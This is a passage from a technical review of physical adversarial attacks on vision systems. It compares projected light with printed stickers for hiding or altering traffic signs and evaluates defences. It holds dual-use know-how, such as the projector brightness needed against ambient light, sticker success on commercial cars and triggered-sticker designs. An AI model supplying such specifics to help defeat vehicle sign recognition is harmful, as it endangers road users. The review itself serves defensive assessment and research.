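SafeSign (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024, *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition*) tries to remove the light from the picture before recognition. It assumes that the interference differs between views of the sign, so that several pictures together contain enough information to restore the sign. One network produces training examples by adding interference to different parts of clean signs. A second network learns to combine several altered pictures into one repaired picture, which goes to an unchanged recogniser.

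SafeSign, which repairs pictures of signs, was tested with three recognisers and 3,000 generated pictures for each of four attacks: infrared spots, laser lines, shadows and projections like those of Lovisotto and colleagues. Accuracy on the repaired pictures averaged 94.7%, 54.8 percentage points higher than without the repair. On unaltered signs, the repair changed accuracy by less than 0.5 points on average. Six pictures per sign were enough for the repair to work. Recognisers adversarially trained on all four attacks still scored 13.8 points lower than SafeSign.

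This is the closest to a direct test of a defence designed for projected light, but it did not involve projecting any light. Cao and colleagues also chose the pictures for each input at random from all those of the same type of sign, whereas a camera on a road would see one sign under one pattern in every frame. If the interference varied more between the test pictures than it would between those frames, it was easier to remove in the test than it would be on a road.

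The repair network is trained to make the recogniser give the correct label, and its training objective contains no term for how closely the repaired picture resembles the real sign. The network is in effect part of the recogniser, and an attacker who knew about it could compute a pattern against both together. Cao and colleagues did not test such an attack. SafeSign also can't repair a sign until a detector has found it, and the projections against YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN were meant to prevent detection.

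MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026), in *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a training method called LAMDA. It assumes that a network will make fewer mistakes if it learns to connect a sign with a description of its appearance, such as a red octagon. A vision-language model writes the descriptions, and a text encoder turns them and the signs' names into lists of numbers. The training loss is

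$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{label}}+\mathcal L_{\text{description}}+\mathcal L_{\text{name}}.$$

The first term of the training loss is the ordinary classification error. The second brings the network's internal representation of a picture closer to the description of the correct sign, and the third teaches the network which signs have similar names. The language components are not needed after training, so recognition takes no longer than before.

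LAMDA's tests included no projector. The closest test simulated an attack with natural light, such as sunlight or reflections, on two standard traffic-sign datasets, GTSRB from Germany and LISA from the United States.

| Signs and network | Accuracy under light attack, ordinary training | Accuracy under light attack, LAMDA | Change in clean accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 79.4% | +3.98 |
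| GTSRB, ResNet-34 | 73.8% | 76.1% | +3.91 |
| GTSRB, Swin-T | 75.6% | 76.6% | +0.51 |
| GTSRB, ViT-B/16 | 71.1% | 75.4% | +1.01 |
| LISA, ResNet-18 | 48.4% | 50.9% | −0.23 |
| LISA, ResNet-34 | 42.3% | 55.5% | +0.88 |
| LISA, Swin-T | 40.8% | 52.1% | +0.85 |
| LISA, ViT-B/16 | 43.3% | 44.7% | +0.97 |

LAMDA helped in every case with almost no loss of clean accuracy, but the networks still misread about half of the attacked LISA signs. The clean results on GTSRB also need independent confirmation, because adding the gains to the starting accuracies gives 99.99% for all four networks, which is surprisingly uniform for such different designs.

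As with adversarial training, the attacker did not adapt to the defence. MohajerAnsari and colleagues computed the altered pictures on two other networks and left attacks on the defended network to future work. In their only physical test, which used printed patches on one speed-limit sign, correct labels rose from 6 to 12 out of 16.

Random resizing again did poorly in their comparison with older defences. It reduced clean accuracy on GTSRB by 22 to 23 points for the two ResNets and by 3 to 4 points for the two transformers, and it lowered accuracy under the light attack in all eight cases. Randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of a picture, improved accuracy under the light attack in three of the eight cases, and never by more than 1.8 points. It reduced clean accuracy on one LISA network by 72 points.

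### Changing the light or adding sensors

A defender can also make the projection itself less effective or obtain information that the projector can't change. Few of these measures have been tested against computed patterns.

| Measure | Assumption about the attack | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on the object | The attacker has no brighter projector | Indirect test with a floodlight |
| Saturated features | Added light can't alter a feature that is already at maximum brightness | Proposal only |
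| Different camera sensitivity | The pattern works only at some settings | One pattern on one sign |
| Consistency over time | The error appears or disappears suddenly | Test on lidar, not on projection |
| Several cameras | The pattern fails from some positions | Tests of attacks from several views, but not of this defence |
| Lidar, radar or a map | The attacker can change only the visible appearance | No direct test of a computed pattern |

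Gnanasambandam and colleagues suggest constantly illuminating the object with patterns chosen in advance, but leave this to future research. The floodlight in the stop-sign study was in effect a plain version of this defence. It weakened the attack even though Lovisotto and colleagues computed a new pattern for each light level, so it is the only measure here tested against an attacker who adapted to it.

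The floodlight did little to protect Lisa-CNN, though, and an attacker can use a stronger projector. Hiding a sign lit to 600 lux would take about 1,600 lux from the projector, twice what the study's projector provided, at the ratio of projector light to ambient light that still defeated YOLOv3 almost every time. The floodlight's effect on ordinary recognition is unknown, because there are no error rates for the sign under the floodlight alone.

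Gnanasambandam and colleagues also propose bringing an object's key features close to saturation, which would shrink the feasible set. If ambient light already gives a white letter a camera value of 0.9 out of 1, the projector can brighten it by at most 0.1 and can't darken it. The defence works best for features that are meant to be white. If the red field of a stop sign reached the maximum in all three colour channels, it would turn white and the sign would lose the colour that helps identify it. Automatic exposure may also darken the picture and undo the saturation.

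Changing the camera's sensitivity probably offers little protection. The pattern on the metal stop sign failed only at the highest of the five settings tested, and an attacker who expected that setting could try to compute a pattern for it.

Checks over time work well against some other attacks. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) reports a detection rate above 98% for false cars inserted into single frames of lidar data (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). These cars appear suddenly, without a plausible history. A projector that is already on when the vehicle arrives causes no sudden change, because the detector misses the sign from the start. The check would be more useful if the camera had recognised the sign before the attacker switched the projector on, or if the detector still found it in some frames.

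A second camera helps only if its view differs enough from the first camera's. If two cameras are 30 cm apart on a car, their viewing angles to a sign 10 metres away differ by less than 2°, while the stop-sign patterns allowed for angles up to 30° either way. Fixed cameras around an entrance can be much farther apart, so a pattern computed for one position would probably be less effective from the others. However, VIPA's patterns caused errors in 75% of trials from positions that the attack had not used.

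*Phantom of the ADAS* proposes GhostBusters, a camera-only check for projected images of whole objects. Four small networks assess the object's light, context, surface and depth, and their combined results determine whether it is classified as real. The check reached a detection rate of 99.4% with no false alarms. If an adversarial pattern were projected onto a real stop sign, the sign's depth and context would still be correct, and only the light and surface would look wrong. The reported result doesn't show whether those two cues are enough to detect the attack.

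Lidar and radar can reveal a parked car that a projection has hidden from the camera. They are less useful for a stop sign, because its meaning depends mainly on its colour and lettering. Lidar might still recognise the octagonal shape, and a map might record the junction. Attackers can project infrared patterns too, so infrared cameras are not a safe alternative. Cao and colleagues mention physical barriers around signs and signs that broadcast their meaning by radio, but consider hardware changes too expensive for wide use.

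Extra sensors also help only if the software acts on their readings when they conflict with the camera's. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian had radar and ultrasonic sensors, but there was no solid person on the road for them to detect.

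## Projected light compared with printed patches

The floodlight that weakened projected patterns on a stop sign would probably do little against a sticker, because a projector only adds to the light reaching the sign, while ink changes the share of that light the surface reflects.

### Contrast in dim rooms and in sunlight

On a matt surface, the light that reaches the camera is proportional to the surface's reflectance multiplied by the light falling on it. Suppose a print has a pale area with reflectance $\rho_1$ and a dark area with reflectance $\rho_2$, and the same ambient light $E$ falls on both. The ratio of their brightnesses is

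$$\frac{\rho_1E}{\rho_2E}=\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2}.$$

The ambient light cancels out, so a print that reflects 90% in one place and 5% in another has a ratio of 18 in an office, at dusk and at noon. For a projector that adds up to $P$ lux to a uniform surface, the ratio between the brightest and darkest points is

$$\frac{\rho(E+P)}{\rho E}=1+\frac{P}{E}.$$

This time the reflectance cancels out and the ambient light remains. The table sets $P$ to 800 lux, the amount of white light that Lovisotto and colleagues projected onto their stop sign.

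| Ambient light | Ratio with 800 lux projected | Ratio of the print | Projector light needed to match the print |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 7.7 | 18 | 2,040 lux |
| 600 lux | 2.3 | 18 | 10,200 lux |
| 18,000 lux | 1.04 | 18 | 306,000 lux |

The projector would have needed to deliver about 380 times as much light to match the print's contrast on a sunny day. Below about 47 lux, the projection has the higher contrast. In near darkness, a camera may capture little of a print until a lamp or headlight shines on it, while a projected pattern supplies its own light.

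The print's ratio is somewhat idealised, because the pale and dark areas of a print also reflect a little light as a mirror does. If this shine added 4% of the incoming light to each area, the ratio would fall to about 10, still higher than the projector's ratio in every row.

The calculation also favours the projector by assuming a uniform surface. A stop sign has white letters on a red field. A sticker covers the letters in any light, but a projector has to hide them by brightening the field around them. Suppose, for illustration, that the letters reflect 80% of the light in the camera's green channel and the field reflects 10%. The field must then receive eight times as much light as the letters for them to disappear in that channel. By adding 800 lux to the field, the projector can achieve a ratio of 7.7 when the ambient light is 120 lux, which is almost enough, but only 2.3 when it is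 600 lux.

A constant contrast ratio doesn't guarantee constant success, though. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports that 30 printed patches, tested at five levels of light, became less effective as the light grew stronger. Possible causes are overexposure and a shift in the recorded colours away from those the pattern relied on. Lost contrast is an unlikely cause. The test used 540 photographs, or 18 for each patch, so it couldn't cover every combination of light, distance and angle.

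### Printed attacks from 2016 to 2019

The first attacks on real cameras used printed images. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures and photographed them with a phone, and the photographs still fooled a classifier. The same year, Sharif and colleagues designed spectacle frames to defeat face recognition. They also introduced a score for how well a printer can reproduce an attack's colours, which many later attacks use. *The Translucent Patch* (2020) lists both experiments among the early physical attacks.

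Brown and colleagues' adversarial patch of 2017 was more general, because an attacker could put the same print into many different scenes. According to *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023), the attacker can make the patch without knowing the lighting, the camera angle, the type of classifier or the other objects in view. However, *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) notes that changes of viewpoint and other natural variations prevent such patches from fooling classifiers consistently.

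Eykholt and colleagues then computed stickers and posters for stop signs that kept fooling classifiers as the distance and angle changed. Their results need the same caution as the projector results on Lisa-CNN and Gtsrb-CNN, because those two narrowly trained classifiers came from Eykholt and colleagues' work.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently misled a car's perception system in real driving, and presents this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classifier. The experiments established that a print can cause errors in the physical world, but they are too old to show much about how often one would fool a car sold today.

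### Stickers on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues tested printed stickers on four car models from 2023 and 2024. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave five functions to attack.

Wang and colleagues chose three published methods for hiding signs. RP₂ adapts Eykholt and colleagues' stickers to object detectors, and SIB and FTE are later methods from 2019 and 2022. Nobody outside the manufacturers has the parameters of the cars' networks, so the researchers computed each sticker on one of two public detectors, YOLOv5 or Faster R-CNN. They tested all 30 combinations of the three methods, two detectors and five functions, with three drives for each.

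The test car drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, in 25,000 to 30,000 lux of ambient light. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or while passing a speed limit sign.

The stickers succeeded in 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%), compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on networks unknown to the attacker. One of the successful stickers came from RP₂ and the other from SIB. Both hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs.

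These two successes are the strongest evidence for print's advantage in daylight. At 25,000 lux, a projector that adds 800 lux would brighten the sign by about 3%. The stickers needed no extra light, and they worked on a commercial system whose parameters the researchers didn't have.

The other 28 results show that a printed attack usually doesn't transfer to a real product. Wang and colleagues estimate that their tests represent at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all the sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

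### Why hiding a sign from a car is hard

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars keep signs in memory. To test this, they placed a sign in front of a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. If such a car recognises a sign even once, a sticker that prevents recognition for the rest of the approach will not stop the car from responding to the sign.

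They turned this into an estimate of success for the whole system. Let $d$ be the distance from which the car normally detects the sign, and divide it into $n$ equal bands. If the attack fools a share $f_i$ of the frames in band $i$, the estimate is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,d/(nvt)},$$

where $v$ is the car's speed and $t$ is the time it needs to memorise a sign. The exponent is the number of chances the car has in each band. With five chances in total and an attack that fools 80% of frames throughout, the estimate is $0.8^5$, or 33%. An attack that creates a false sign needs only one success, so at the same rate it would work more than 99.9% of the time.

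The next table applies the estimate to the stickers under white-box conditions, averaged over several speeds and memorisation times.

| Printed method | Frames fooled, average | Frames fooled, worst and best distance band | Estimate for the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 10.0% and 100% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 56.6% and 100% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 3.1% and 88.9% | 5.2% |

The printed RP₂ attack fooled the classifier in every frame taken between 25 and 30 metres from the sign, but in only a tenth of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that tracks the sign across frames would therefore almost certainly recognise it while approaching. Projected patterns face the same problem.

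Memory can't explain all of the failures. The one car that did not keep the sign in memory resisted all six stickers made for its function. The low speed may also have made the attacks look weaker than they would be on a road, because by the study's formula, a car at 5 mph has six times as many chances to memorise a sign as a car at 30 mph.

### Point by point

| Point of comparison | Projected pattern | Printed patch |
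|---|---|---|
| Access to the target | A position with a view of it | Contact with it, or a place beside it |
| Duration | As long as the projector runs | Until somebody removes it |
| Selectivity | The attacker chooses the moment | Normally affects every suitable camera that passes |
| Traces left | None on the target | The print itself |
| Area covered | Up to the whole side facing the projector | From a small sticker to a poster over the whole sign |
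| Range of colours | Depends on the surface and the ambient light | Depends on the inks, and includes near-black |
| Ambient light | Washes the pattern out | Leaves the contrast intact, though success can still fall |
| Line of sight | From projector to target and from target to camera | From print to camera |
| Change of camera position | Tolerated if the pattern allows for it | Tolerated if the pattern allows for it |
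| Movement of the target | Pattern slides off | Print moves with the target |
| Visibility to people | Pattern, projector and sometimes the beam | Print |
| Equipment on site | Projector, with power and steady aim | None after placement |

Unlike a printed patch, a projector lets the attacker choose when to attack, but every camera pointed at the object at that moment records the same pattern. If two cars approach a sign together, the attacker can't hide the sign from only one of them.

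A sticker can also be selective. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, describe a sticker for a stop sign that causes no error under normal conditions. When somebody shines green light on it, the detector misses the sign. In another example, a traffic cone placed nearby makes the detector report a "no passing" sign. The search for the sticker's pattern $\delta$ has to satisfy several conditions at once:

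$$f(x+\delta)=y_0,\qquad f(x+\delta+c_k)=y_k.$$

Here $x$ is the sign, $y_0$ its correct label, $c_k$ a trigger such as the green light or the cone, and $y_k$ the wrong output the attacker wants under that trigger. Each added trigger makes a suitable pattern harder to find. TPatch, an earlier triggered sticker, relied on sound to disturb the camera's stabiliser. This required a camera of the same model and a sound source close to the target.

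Jiang and colleagues tested their stickers with a small unmanned ground vehicle. The green-light version combines the two kinds of attack, since someone has to put the sticker on the sign and later shine the light on it. The light needs only the right colour, not a detailed pattern, but unlike a cone, it has to be visible against the ambient light.

A projection leaves no trace on the sign, which matters mostly after an incident. An investigator who inspects the sign can find a sticker, but may need the car's stored video to detect a projection. During the attack, a projection is easier to trace than a sticker, because the projector is on site and its operator may be too.

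Projected and printed patterns behave almost alike when the camera moves and the object doesn't, because both lie on the object's surface. If the object itself moves, only a printed pattern automatically moves with it. A pattern printed on a T-shirt, for example, follows the wearer, although the cloth creases. Biton and colleagues recommend print for moving or hollow objects.

The sources disagree about whether people would notice projected light or printed patches sooner. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) argues that tuning a patch's content, shape, size and position for the strongest effect inevitably makes it conspicuous, and Hu also lists poor stealth among the weaknesses of stickers. Biton and colleagues, however, conclude that projected patterns are more conspicuous than printed ones. To avoid attention, some methods make a printed patch resemble the graffiti that people already see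 on road signs.

### What "contactless" leaves out

*Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) divides physical attacks into contact-based and contactless ones, and defines contactless attacks as those that use optical effects such as illumination without altering the object. This definition is accurate for the attack itself but omits the preparation. Most projector methods first measure how the target responds to light, using from six photographs to tens of thousands of test projections.

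An attacker can take these measurements without touching the target, but needs a view of it and time beside it. Lovisotto and colleagues recorded their test colours in less than two minutes. A road sign flashing through 27 colours is probably more noticeable than the finished pattern, so people protecting a site could treat unexplained coloured light on a sign as a warning.

An attacker can sometimes take the measurements elsewhere, as Lovisotto and colleagues did when they reused their indoor patterns at dusk. Zhou and colleagues assume that an attacker could buy or find an identical object and collect the data from it. This is realistic for a standard road sign or a common car, but harder for an object with unusual paint or wear.

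In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, the researchers calibrated the projector and camera once for the room and could then impersonate several enrolled users. By contrast, they write, each printed object usually needs its own extensive calibration before it is made. Hu's coloured-light attack needs no measurement of the target, because the attack is worked out on digital pictures.

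Like projected light, some printed attacks don't require contact with the target. Brown and colleagues' patch works when placed beside the target, and a poster of a false sign doesn't have to be attached to a real one. Attackers wear adversarial spectacles or masks on their own faces, so access is not an obstacle.

A site assessment is therefore more useful if it considers where an attacker could stand, for how long, and whether the same kind of object is available elsewhere. An assessor cannot determine any of these from the fact that an attack is contactless.

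### Tests of both kinds on the same object

Direct comparisons of projected light and printed patches are rare. Most projector studies compare their method only with other projector methods, as Huang and Ling do. Biton and colleagues compared stickers with projected patches on a toy car, a small stop sign, a potted plant and a cup. They kept the patch size and camera position the same for both versions, and the ambient light was 100 lux.

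The camera had two lenses. The table gives the YOLOv3 detector's confidence for the picture from one lens, then the higher of its confidences for the two pictures. Lower confidence means a stronger attack.

| Object | Sticker, one lens | Projection, one lens | Sticker, higher of two | Projection, higher of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Car | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.59 |
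| Potted plant | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Cup | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.53 |

The projection had lower scores in every row. With a detection threshold of 0.4, the value Lovisotto and colleagues used for YOLOv3, it would hide all four objects from one lens but only the stop sign from the pair. The two lenses are close together, so such patterns may depend strongly on the exact viewpoint, though differences between runs could also have contributed.

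The researchers used another attack method to test the potted plant on three more detectors. The bare plant scored 0.96, 0.68 and 0.71. The scores barely changed with the sticker (0.96, 0.71 and 0.70) but fell to 0.56, 0.48 and 0.41 with the projection.

Biton and colleagues' experiment changed both the medium and the way the pattern was prepared, so its results do not establish that light is the stronger medium. They improved the projected patch step by step on the real object, in front of the real camera, but computed the sticker on digital images and printed it without any such correction. Separating the two effects would require testing a digitally computed patch projected without adjustment and a sticker prepared with feedback from the real scene.

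Poor preparation could explain much of the stickers' weakness. In a separate test with five objects, digitally inserted patches lowered the detectors' average confidence from 0.97 to 0.66, but the same patches on paper lowered it only to 0.90. Biton and colleagues attribute the smaller drop partly to printed colours, and report that 99% of the pixels differed between the digital and printed patches. But 78% of the pixels also differed between photographs of an unchanged scene taken 30 seconds apart, so that count is weak evidence by itself. The size of the differences is better evidence, since the largest change in any pixel averaged 221 for the printed patches and 75 for the unchanged scene.

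The average $L_2$ distance from the unaltered scene was 26,296 for projected patches and 6,606 for stickers, and the largest change in any pixel averaged 219 and 49 respectively. Biton and colleagues take this to mean that stickers distort the scene less. But the sticker figures are lower than those for the unchanged scene, where the average $L_2$ distance was 8,264 and the largest change 75, and a visible sticker should change a picture more than camera noise does. Either the two sets of figures come from pictures that aren't comparable, or these stickers were unusually faint, which would help to explain why they failed.

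The conditions favoured the projector as well, since 100 lux is dim and the objects were small and close.

Liu and colleagues also compared projection with printed attacks on faces, but their score rests partly on votes about pictures.

### Why separate success rates can't rank them

Few studies compare projected light and printed patches directly, and success rates from separate studies are hard to compare because the tests differed. Hu's projected colours fooled a classifier in 82% of outdoor street-sign samples, while Wang and colleagues' stickers succeeded in 6.67% of combinations. Hu's search could query the attacked classifier, and each sample was a picture of a sign. Wang and colleagues attacked unknown commercial systems, and a car had many chances to recognise the sign in each run.

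The results for FTE, a printed method, varied greatly with the test. Wang and colleagues' version fooled the detector it was computed for in 98.7% of cases, almost exactly the figure in the original paper, but it failed in all 30 runs on the commercial cars. This gap is larger than most published differences between print and light.

Even two studies that both count video frames may measure different things. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates over frames don't allow a fair comparison of patches, and that many papers show isolated successes that hide the limits of an attack. Its own test protocol displays the patches on screens, so one pattern can be swapped for another while the rest of the scene stays the same. Guesmi and colleagues also call for standard benchmarks for physical attacks.

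A screen emits its own light, so it can't stand in for ink or a projection in a test of ambient light. A fair comparison would need a real print and a real projector on the same object, with each pattern prepared for its own medium. It would have to repeat the same approach at several light levels and include a plain sticker and plain projector light as controls. It would then measure the light level at which print becomes more effective than projection, which would probably differ from one recognition system to another.
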